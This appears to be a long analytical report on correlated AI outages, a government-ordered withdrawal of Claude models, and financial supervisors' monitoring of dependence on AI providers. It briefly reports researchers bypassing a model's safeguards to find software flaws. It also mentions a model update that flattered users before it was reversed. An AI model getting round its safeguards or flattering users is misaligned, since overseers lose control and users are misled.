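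A smaller supplier could still have failed without anyone reporting it. Shared infrastructure has caused joint outages before. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes one from June 2025, when Google Cloud copied a faulty setting around the world within seconds and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services then failed because they relied on outside storage that went down with Google's cloud. A customer who bought from both companies for safety could have lost both. In October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's databases spread to other Amazon services and disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat.

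Another possibility is that people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's, which fits this explanation. A possible precedent is June 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude were both down and the search service Perplexity reported that a surge in requests had put it over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

However, OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra traffic. ChatGPT is also much bigger than the services its new users would have come from. On Downdetector, where people report faults, US reports that day peaked at over 35,000 for ChatGPT, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. These counts are only a rough guide to each service's size, and software that keeps retrying failed requests can create far more traffic than its users would. But software that switches provider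 automatically would normally use OpenAI's API, which other programs connect to, whereas the affected components OpenAI listed belonged to ChatGPT and Codex.

Switching from ChatGPT is a better explanation for the complaints about Gemini. Tauschek dates them to between about 14:45 and 15:15, which almost exactly matches the half-hour before OpenAI applied its fix. Users leaving ChatGPT could plausibly have strained Gemini, although a brief fault at Google would look the same from outside.

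### How often coincidence would produce a triple outage

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how often three unconnected services would fail together. In early September, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. Notebookcheck converts these to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. IsDown's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026) records a 3.2-hour Claude outage on 5 June, and another IsDown report records one of 3.4 hours on 24 August.

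One three-hour outage a month, or nine hours in 90 days, is therefore a reasonable assumption for each service. It is a guess for Grok. Let *λ* be the number of outages each service has per year and *d* the length of each outage in years. A triple outage begins when one service fails while the other two are already down. If the outages happen independently and at random times, the expected number of triple outages per year is about

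3*λ*³*d*²

With 12 three-hour outages a year, this is 0.0006 triple outages a year, or one in about 1,650 years. As in the earlier calculation for ten organisations, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how changing some of them affects it.

| Assumptions | Expected frequency of a triple outage |
|---|---|
| Three services, each with one three-hour outage a month | Once in 1,650 years |
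| Any three of five such services | Once in 165 years |
| Any three of five, with all outages in the busiest 50 hours of the week | Once in 15 years |
| Three services, counting every incident in a provider's log | Five times a year |

The second row counts all ten possible sets of three among five services, because people would have been just as struck if Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot had been one of the three. The third row assumes that services fail when demand is high or when engineers are at work making changes. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that Downdetector's reports about Copilot cluster on weekdays.

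The last row is based on OpenAI's public log, which lists 36 incidents for July and 19 for August, and on the assumptions that each lasted two hours and that the other two providers had as many. Many such incidents affect only one feature or a few users, so most of these triple outages would go unnoticed. The events of 3 September were much more serious, so one of the first three rows is a better comparison for them.

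Even if coincidence produces such a morning only once in 1,650 years, that would not prove that the outages had a shared cause, because the other explanations may be rare too. A fair comparison would require knowing how often a single fault disables all three services without appearing on any large cloud company's status page, and nobody has published that.

The calculation also tests only whether all three outages were unconnected. The first reports of trouble with Claude and Grok came seven minutes apart. If each service had one outage a month at a random time, only about one Claude outage in 3,000 would start that close to a Grok outage. If a problem in Memphis caused both, only the timing of ChatGPT's outage would be a coincidence. A three-hour ChatGPT outage would overlap with about one in 120 such joint outages, or one in 36 if all outages happen in the busiest 50 hours of the week.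 A shared cause for two outages and a coincidental third is therefore more plausible than three unrelated outages, but Anthropic would have to confirm that the problem in Memphis caused Claude's.

### What Ookla's count measures

A single morning is also weak evidence of whether AI services are becoming less reliable. Ookla, a company that analyses network performance, examined 3.72 million US Downdetector reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, and Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The reports covered 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results.

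Ookla counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. The four AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

Disruption days made up 43% of that quarter for Claude. The threshold is meant to pick out exceptional days, but it uses one median for all 471 days, a period in which Claude grew enormously. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July.

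Growth alone can produce such a result. Suppose a service gets 2 reports a day until mid-July 2025, 20 a day for the rest of that year, and 250 a day in 2026, only because it has more users. Its median over the 471 days is 20, so the threshold is 200. Every day in 2026 counts as a disruption day, although the service is as reliable as before.

The same threshold can miss serious problems at a service that was already large. ChatGPT had four of the five highest daily report counts for any AI service in the data, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but few of its days reach ten times its median because that median is high. Its typical number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

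Growth probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The three services other than Claude had 12 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, compared with at most six a year earlier. Reports about Claude nearly tripled from February to March 2026, which is fast even for a growing service, so Claude may well have failed more often. Comparing each day with the previous month, or dividing reports by the number of users, would help separate the effect of growth from that of more frequent failures. NoCode.tech also notes that the data do not measure how long outages last or how much of the time a service is available.

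The count also doesn't show that services fail together. It adds up each service's disruption days separately, so the 51 days could fall on mostly different dates or include many dates when two services failed at once. Measuring correlated failure would require the date of each disruption.

### A working model withdrawn by law

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer.

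The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not cover American citizens, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Customers had essentially no notice, whereas SpaceX and Anthropic must give each other 90 days' notice to end their agreement on computing capacity.

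Customers could hardly have predicted the order. It came in an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had previously held that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

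The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

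The most detailed public account of the effect on a customer comes from a lawsuit by Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion sued the US government on 23 June, saying it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

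These are allegations, and a company asking a court to block an order has an incentive to describe the harm as irreparable. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. Legion's claim is more believable if it means that competitors could move ahead while Legion's engineers adjusted, though these would mainly be companies that used other providers' models, since every other customer lost Fable 5 too. The lawsuit doesn't show how much work stopped across Anthropic's customers.

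The damage from a withdrawal depends on how quickly and fully customers can replace one provider with another. The US Department of War's move away from Anthropic gives a rough idea of how quickly a very large organisation can do this. Fortune (2026) reports that the department fell out with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of Claude, and said in mid-June that it had since moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models. That took about three months. The department chose to leave and could plan the move, whereas Fable 5's customers had to adjust overnight.

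Many of the usual technical precautions did not help, because there was no technical fault. Customers could rent Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Using all four would have protected a company against the failure of any one cloud, but the order cut off access through all of them. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 only because the order named particular models rather than applying to the whole company.

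A rival American provider would have been a good substitute in June, but it is subject to the same government. Mayer Brown notes that on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Models from different companies, running on different chips and clouds, can therefore still depend on one government's decisions. Legal controls can also affect companies that never chose the restricted model themselves. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that such controls may apply to internal tools and AI agents that automatically pass requests to a restricted model.

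### Updates that change a model for everyone

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for it, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

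An agent that had handled a routine debugging job in early June could therefore get a weaker model's answer to the same request in July. This would affect every customer with similar work at about the same time, even though the service was running normally. Customers could see when a weaker model had answered, but Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

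Changes in a model's manner or judgement are harder to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT stayed online, so its availability figures would not have revealed the problem. Users noticed the flattery quickly because they read the answers. A similar change in a model that assesses insurance claims could go unnoticed for much longer, because no single claimant sees enough decisions to spot the pattern.

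The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which did not involve a language model, shows how expensive a faulty update can be. The security company sent its customers a defective file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that models losses for insurers, estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

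An ordinary AI outage should cost much less per hour than the CrowdStrike outage did, because most customers can still use their computers and the service returns for everyone once the provider fixes it. A bad model update is more like the CrowdStrike case. The provider might reverse it in an afternoon, but each customer would then have to find and correct the model's wrong decisions one by one. The $5.4 billion figure is not a forecast for such a case, because it reflects how many flights, shops and hospitals depended on the crashed computers. The cost of a bad AI update would depend on what people had allowed the model to decide.

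### Nine outages in six days

Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine failures between 12 and 17 November 2026. They affected Microsoft 365, US air traffic, the business software company Workday, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency, Apple and the hotel company Marriott. None of the reporting attributed them to a cyberattack.

Nine outages in six days may not be unusual. If 550 organisations are prominent enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one a year, the average is nine every six days. The real numbers are unknown. Journalists also look harder for outages after a few large ones have made headlines, so the list may include smaller failures that would have gone unreported in October.

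Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency reportedly told Congress that the outages were related to work on fixing security flaws. According to Surfing Complexity, though, explicit reporting supported this only for the agency's own outage. Even if the explanation is right for some of the others, those outages need not share a faulty component or supplier. When many organisations hurry to install different fixes, each can make its own mistake, so outages become more common for all of them at the same time.

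## Surveys and official monitoring of dependence on AI providers

The best data on dependence on AI providers come from finance, because financial supervisors can question firms before an outage exposes their dependence. Banks and insurers need permission to operate, and supervisors already collect information about their outside suppliers and technical failures, so supervisors can add questions about AI to the same inquiries.

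Official data on financial firms' use of AI are sparse. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses. According to its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a large majority collected data on how much financial firms use AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often.

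### The British survey of 2024

Some of the most detailed public figures come from a joint survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run every two years. The third edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and outside companies supplied a third of all the uses, up from 17% in 2022.

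Each firm listed its top three providers of cloud computing, models and data. The three most frequently named cloud providers received 73% of the mentions, slightly less than in 2022. The share of the top three model providers rose from 18% to 44%, and that of the top three data providers rose from 25% to 33%.

These percentages measure how often firms named a provider, not how much they spent with it, so they can understate concentration. Suppose ten banks with equal model budgets each spend 90% with the same company and 5% with each of two small suppliers that no other bank uses. If each bank names all three of its providers, the top three overall get 12 of the 30 mentions, or 40%, but 91% of the money. The percentages can also overstate concentration. If the banks instead split their spending almost equally among the same ten providers, but all listed the same three as their largest, those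 three would get 100% of the mentions but little more than 30% of the money. The Financial Stability Board's own summary describes the cloud figure as a share of "cloud usage", without making this distinction.

The survey also used a broad definition of AI. Foundation models made up only 17% of the uses. Gradient boosting, an older method that combines many simple prediction rules, was the most common technique at 32%. The 44% figure therefore doesn't measure dependence on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although the spread of foundation models may explain part of the increase.

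Firms mostly did not use AI for their most important decisions. More than half of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 16% of all uses, and 12% of those based on foundation models, as highly important to their business.

All these figures are now out of date. The Bank of England and the FCA have since published a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which was still under way in July.

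A smaller, less formal survey this year dealt specifically with concentration. The Bank of England and the FCA run an AI consortium of people from banks, technology companies and universities, and one of its working groups surveyed people in its members' professional network. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, the answers suggested that there were few alternatives to the main suppliers of models and computing power. The answers also suggested that firms relied more on AI delivered as an online service than on models they hosted themselves, which may make a supplier harder to replace.

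The minutes don't give the number of respondents or any percentages, and people in the members' network may not be typical of the industry. The survey is useful for deciding what to ask a representative sample, but it can't show how concentrated the market is.

### Four tests applied to one bank

To judge how much harm the failure of a bank's AI products would do, the Financial Stability Board recommends looking at criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic relevance, and suggests ways to measure each. The number of products a bank buys is a poor guide to this harm.

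Calder, an invented bank, buys software from one vendor to check payments for fraud and from another to check customers against sanctions lists. Its staff also use a chatbot to draft memos.

- **Criticality** is whether losing a service could seriously impair the bank's survival, its critical operations or its ability to meet its main legal duties. Both kinds of checking are critical for Calder, because it can't safely or lawfully do without them. The chatbot is not, even though staff use it all day.
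- **Concentration** is reliance on one provider or a few. Calder has separate contracts for its two critical services, but both vendors build on the same model. The Board suggests counting the critical services that depend on a single provider or on closely connected ones. For Calder, the answer is two.
- **Substitutability** is how easily the bank could replace a service. One suggested indicator is the price and performance of rival models on public leaderboards. Four other models score about as well at a similar price, so Calder appears to have plenty of choice. Another indicator is the time needed to switch. The fraud vendor would need three weeks to adapt its software to a new model, and Calder would need eight more to make sure that it didn't block honest customers.
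- **Systemic relevance** is how much a failure would affect other institutions or the whole financial system. If only Calder stops processing payments, many customers can use an account elsewhere. If six of the country's ten largest banks check payments with the same model, shops and employers are in trouble too. Calder doesn't know what the other banks use, but a supervisor can ask them all.

The Board stresses that none of these conditions necessarily creates a systemic risk by itself. If Calder kept its old fraud-checking software ready to run, the same concentration would do much less harm.

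Most authorities only ask firms how many AI applications they use and how many come from outside. A few also ask which applications are critical, but they tend to rely on the firm's own judgement. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that any authority examines substitutability in depth.

### A shared cloud that the index misses

Supervisors who know each provider's market share can calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. If the shares are percentages, the maximum is 10,000. Four model providers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market score

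40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

which is the score that 3.3 equally large providers would have.

Suppose the first, second and fourth providers all run on one cloud, and the third runs on another. The table shows the index for each layer, and how the model index changes if the second and fourth providers have the same owner. This change is one reason to look for connected companies.

| What the index measures | Shares | Index | Equally large providers with the same score |
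|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Models, counting companies with one owner together | 40%, 40%, 20% | 3,600 | 2.8 |
| Clouds under those models | 80%, 20% | 6,800 | 1.5 |

An outage of the larger cloud would affect 80% of the market, but a supervisor looking only at the first row would expect the worst single failure to affect 40%. The cloud index can overstate the risk, though, if model providers can quickly move their customers' work to another cloud.

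Market shares also leave out what customers use the models for. If the smallest provider's model checked most of the country's payments, its failure could do more damage than the failure of the largest provider's model. An index of 3,000 doesn't measure whether the four models make the same mistakes. Finding that out requires testing them on the same questions.

### What firms can't tell a supervisor

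Calder may not know that its two vendors share a model, so it could answer every question honestly without revealing this. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because some of it came from outside the firm. This lack of knowledge grows with each layer of suppliers.

Asking the suppliers would help, but most surveys don't include them, and many AI companies are outside financial supervisors' authority. Firms also classify the same arrangement differently. If two banks buy the same model and adapt it, one may report it as a third-party model and the other as its own. The second bank then seems independent of the supplier, even though it has inherited the faults in the supplier's model. One of the Board's proposed indicators, the share of a firm's third-party software that relies on AI, would at least reveal AI built into other products.

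Even a complete map of suppliers would not show every kind of joint failure. Another working group in the Bank's consortium distinguished fast contagion, which could unfold within minutes of a provider's outage, from errors that spread gradually across firms. The Bank of England minutes record the group's view that gradual errors may become visible only when someone compares several firms. If Calder's model wrongly rejects a certain kind of customer, Calder's records may show only a slight rise in rejections. A supervisor who saw the same rise at six banks in the same week would have reason to suspect the model.

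Questions about switching have a different weakness. Banks answer them with untested predictions, and each bank may assume that it alone will switch. In the four-provider market, if the largest provider failed and its customers moved to the other three in proportion to those providers' sizes, each of the three would have to handle 67% more work. A bank that had successfully practised switching when demand was low might still find its second provider overloaded.

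Banks may also have few alternatives to choose from. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) concludes that British banks can't currently stay competitive without depending on a few international suppliers of AI and cloud computing. The plan draws on discussions with industry, regulators and trade bodies, and gives no figures for market share or switching time. If the plan is right, banks can switch between large providers but can't easily do without all of them.

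People's behavior during an outage can be more informative than their survey answers. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with differences in share trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors used ChatGPT for its absence to affect the market. It doesn't show that anyone lost a critical service, and the method works only for dependence whose effects appear in public data.

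### Surveys beyond finance

Economy-wide surveys usually cover many more firms in less detail. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they plan to within six months. Neither question identifies the supplier, so the answers can show that dependence on AI is growing but not how many providers businesses depend on.

A British government survey from early 2025 found that 16% of firms across the economy had adopted AI. In finance and real estate the figure was 21%, far below the 75% that the Bank and the FCA had found a few months earlier. The two results may be compatible, because the government's category includes property firms and larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to use AI. The 21% figure is a better guide to AI use among firms in finance and real estate as a whole, while the 75% figure better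 reflects use among the institutions that the Bank and the FCA regulate.

The relationships that Cen and colleagues extracted from public documents cover more industries and do name suppliers. But a company doesn't have to disclose every AI supplier publicly, whereas a supervisor can ask about all of them.

### The official view from March to November 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, found little evidence in March 2026 that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk. For example, there was little sign that they used it to decide who gets a loan or insurance, or in their core trading and investment. One main reason, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), was that firms thought advanced AI was too hard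 to interpret and predict for the gains to justify the risks.

This was reassuring about the present, but the protection came from firms' own caution, and firms could become less cautious as the models improved. The committee expected risks to rise, possibly fast. It was particularly concerned about AI agents in payments and financial markets, because a firm that deploys them may gain while others bear part of the harm. For example, if a bank's payment agents save it money but make fraud easier across the system, the bank has too little reason to limit their use.

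The Bank also plans to use simulations to study herding. In April its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, described work with foreign counterparts to find out when AI trading agents might behave alike and make a crisis worse. The work could also explore whether giving the agents different objectives would help. One such effort, Project Logos, has agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, where central banks can observe them.

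These simulations could help show whether copies of a model would misread the same news in the same way, which the Federal Reserve's herding experiment left open. Project Logos could test this by giving every agent the same news, first with all of them running on one model and then with a mixture of models. The result would depend on how closely the simulated market resembled a real one. In July the Bank reported that trading firms used AI with more autonomy mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work, so there is little real behaviour to compare the simulation with.

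By July the Bank of England's main concern about AI models had shifted to cyberattacks. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for that month concludes that rapid progress in the most capable models had significantly increased the risks to financial stability. Such models can find software flaws faster than before, which helps attackers and forces firms to install many more fixes, each of which can cause an outage.

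Someone using AI can attack a bank that uses none, so this risk is separate from dependence on AI providers. The stronger warnings are therefore not evidence that banks had become more dependent on OpenAI or Anthropic since March.

The two channels overlap in places. The July report sets out three scenarios. In the most favourable, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but firms may come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their flaws, which would create a new form of concentration. In the middle scenario, large firms defend themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier, or a precautionary shutdown of its service, disrupts several firms at once. That supplier could be an ordinary software company. In the worst, flaws accumulate faster than firms can fix them, and attackers may exploit the same weakness in many places. The Bank does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

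The same report cites the Bank's survey on systemic risk, in which 82% of respondents in the first half of 2026 named cyberattack among their top five risks to the financial system. The survey took place before the latest models appeared and asked about cyberattack in general, so it measures a long-standing worry rather than a reaction to those models.

In August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank and chair of the Financial Stability Board, took the warning to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter. Bailey called the effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern about advanced AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes the letter as linking this risk to "highly concentrated third-party service providers". On this account, concentration makes an attack more damaging whether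 or not the provider sells AI.

The Bank of England's latest *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from 26 November, refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single AI agents and groups of them. It concludes that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks more prominent and are linking financial firms more closely through "common technologies and providers".

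The November report also warns about connections that arise from how investors and lenders finance AI companies. A pension fund could lose money on an AI company's debt without using any of its products. A fall in the value of AI companies is separate from a failure of their services, although the first could lead to the second if a provider ran out of money.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

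Parliament's Treasury Committee, which examines the work of the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under financial regulators' oversight by the end of 2026.

Breeden (2026) rejects the description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The letter lists the survey, the consortium, meetings with firms, guidance on managing models, and work with foreign authorities. Breeden agrees that stress tests are valuable and says the Bank is adding AI scenarios to its tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and technical failures.

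The Bank has done more than wait, but much of the list is gathering and discussing information. The Bank was still applying general rules that don't single out AI, and reviewing whether further safeguards were needed. That is reasonable if serious dependence develops slowly enough for the Bank to see it coming. The committee's criticism is stronger if adoption can accelerate between surveys two years apart, which the Bank's own warning about rapid change makes plausible. Asking the largest firms about their critical services more often would narrow the disagreement with little extra effort.

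The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, later said that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, told the committee that the government expected to choose the first providers for oversight this year, but she would not name the candidates.

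## What has been tried to reduce the two risks, and how well it works

One remedy for shared mistakes is to have several systems do the same job and accept the majority's answer. Engineers proposed this for ordinary software in the 1970s as N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification.

As with AI models, the benefit depends on whether the programs fail independently. If they always fail on the same inputs, the extra programs achieve nothing.

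### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes radar readings, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

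The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined each appeared in programs from both universities, so the faults did not come from one group of classmates. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

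Supporters of N-version programming objected, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that it is useless.

Independence is also hard to check where it matters most. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs, independence implies they fail together once in 10 billion. Even if joint failures were a hundred times as common, a million tests would have only a 1% chance of revealing one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

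### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers to write the same program is expensive, but AI agents can write dozens of versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents running on 23 models and writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

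| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests failed by the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' joint failures were 3.7 times as common as expected if they failed independently. Most of them were less independent than that ratio suggests, because one very bad program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, joint failures were 155 times as common as expected.

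Most of the failing programs checked the circle condition incorrectly. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent with no failures among its programs that passed the entry tests.

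Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. Failures per million tests averaged 387 for a single program and 131 for a group. They call their results the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program, which caused over half of all failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged 173 failures each. Voting helped much less with the circle mistake, because a group still fails if two of its three members share it. About 32% of the groups failed at least once. Those groups failed 416 tests on average, and none failed more than 419, so nearly all of them probably had the same mistake in common.

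### Votes across 224 problems

One specification is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and held votes among the rest. A program, or a vote, succeeded only if it passed every test for a problem. They measured how much of the possible benefit each vote achieved:

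effectiveness = (success rate of the vote − average success rate of its members) / (success rate if failures were independent − average success rate of its members)

A single program succeeded 88% of the time, and a vote among five succeeded 91%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have succeeded about 95% of the time. Its effectiveness, the share of that potential gain it achieved, was 0.44. When all five programs came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.24. Changing the programming language or the style of the instructions made much less difference than changing the model.

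The choice of models mattered too. Votes among five programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, had an effectiveness of 0.69. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which succeeded 98% of the time on its own. The most reliable pair succeeded 97% of the time. A company that knows which model is best at its work may therefore do better using that model alone.

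These figures come from small or older models and from problems chosen to be neither very easy nor very hard. The calculation also treats all tests of each type as equally difficult, so some of the shortfall may come from hard tests rather than weaknesses specific to AI models.

Comparing outputs can be useful even without a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its flaps and slats. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. This arrangement needs only one of the programs to be right, but it needs a safe way to carry on without either.

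### Checks that do not depend on a second model

Since a different brand doesn't guarantee different mistakes, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring the independence of a particular reviewer from a particular author:

*ρ* = (share of the author's flaws that the reviewer misses) / (share of separately planted flaws that the reviewer misses)

If an AI reviewer misses 10% of the flaws people planted in some code but 30% of those the AI author introduced, *ρ* is 3. The reviewer is then much worse at spotting this author's mistakes than its general record suggests.

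Some checks don't use a language model. An ordinary program can search code for known kinds of error, and a mathematical proof can establish that code meets its specification. Among the faults they cover, these checks are unlikely to miss the same ones a language model misses. But code that meets a wrong specification can still do the wrong thing, so Ghanem argues that people must keep authority over specifications.

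### Training models to make different mistakes

A developer could also train models to differ. In November 2026, Cohen and colleagues analysed this for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals. They asked whether several lenders could train models on the same dataset without all rejecting the same good borrower.

Whether training several models separately on the same data reduces shared mistakes depends on what causes the mistakes. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees the examples. Suppose a training method would wrongly reject a borrower called Sam 20% of the time. If the cause is bad luck in the random choices, three models trained separately on the same data will all reject Sam only 0.8% of the time. If the cause is that 20% of possible datasets contain nobody like Sam, all three will reject Sam 20% of the time, and retraining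 them on the same data won't help.

Cohen and colleagues prove that separate training runs reduce joint mistakes if the training method is "replicable", meaning that it nearly always produces the same model from different datasets when the random choices are the same. The model's mistakes then depend mainly on those random choices, so lenders can reduce the mistakes they share by each using different ones.

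If the mistakes come from the data, the lenders need more data. The rare group in the earlier example had a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 records. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. The lenders could instead split the existing records and train each model on a different part. This would make the models' mistakes independent, but each model would have less data to learn from and would probably make more mistakes.

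These are theorems about fairly simple models. A bank that rents a finished language model can't retrain it, so it would need the provider's help to use this idea.

### Keeping a second provider ready

Running several models all the time costs more than using one and switching to another when it fails. A fallback provider protects against outages and withdrawals, but not against wrong answers that nobody has noticed.

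Calder, the invented bank from the previous section, would need 11 weeks to switch its fraud checks to a new model, so it has to do that work before an outage. Three things must be ready:

- Instructions that work with the second model. A prompt written for one model may produce different decisions from another, and Calder has to repeat its tests whenever either model changes.
- Access to customers' records, with the necessary security and legal approvals. The connection must not pass through the provider that has failed.
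- Enough computing capacity. Calder can pay to reserve it, or send the second provider a share of its payments every day. Daily use also reveals a broken connection before an emergency does.

Suppose reserving capacity costs Calder £25,000 a month, and its main provider has one three-hour outage a month. Calder then pays £300,000 a year to cover 36 hours of outages, or about £8,300 an hour, plus the cost of testing. That could be worthwhile for the fraud checks but not for the chatbot that drafts memos.

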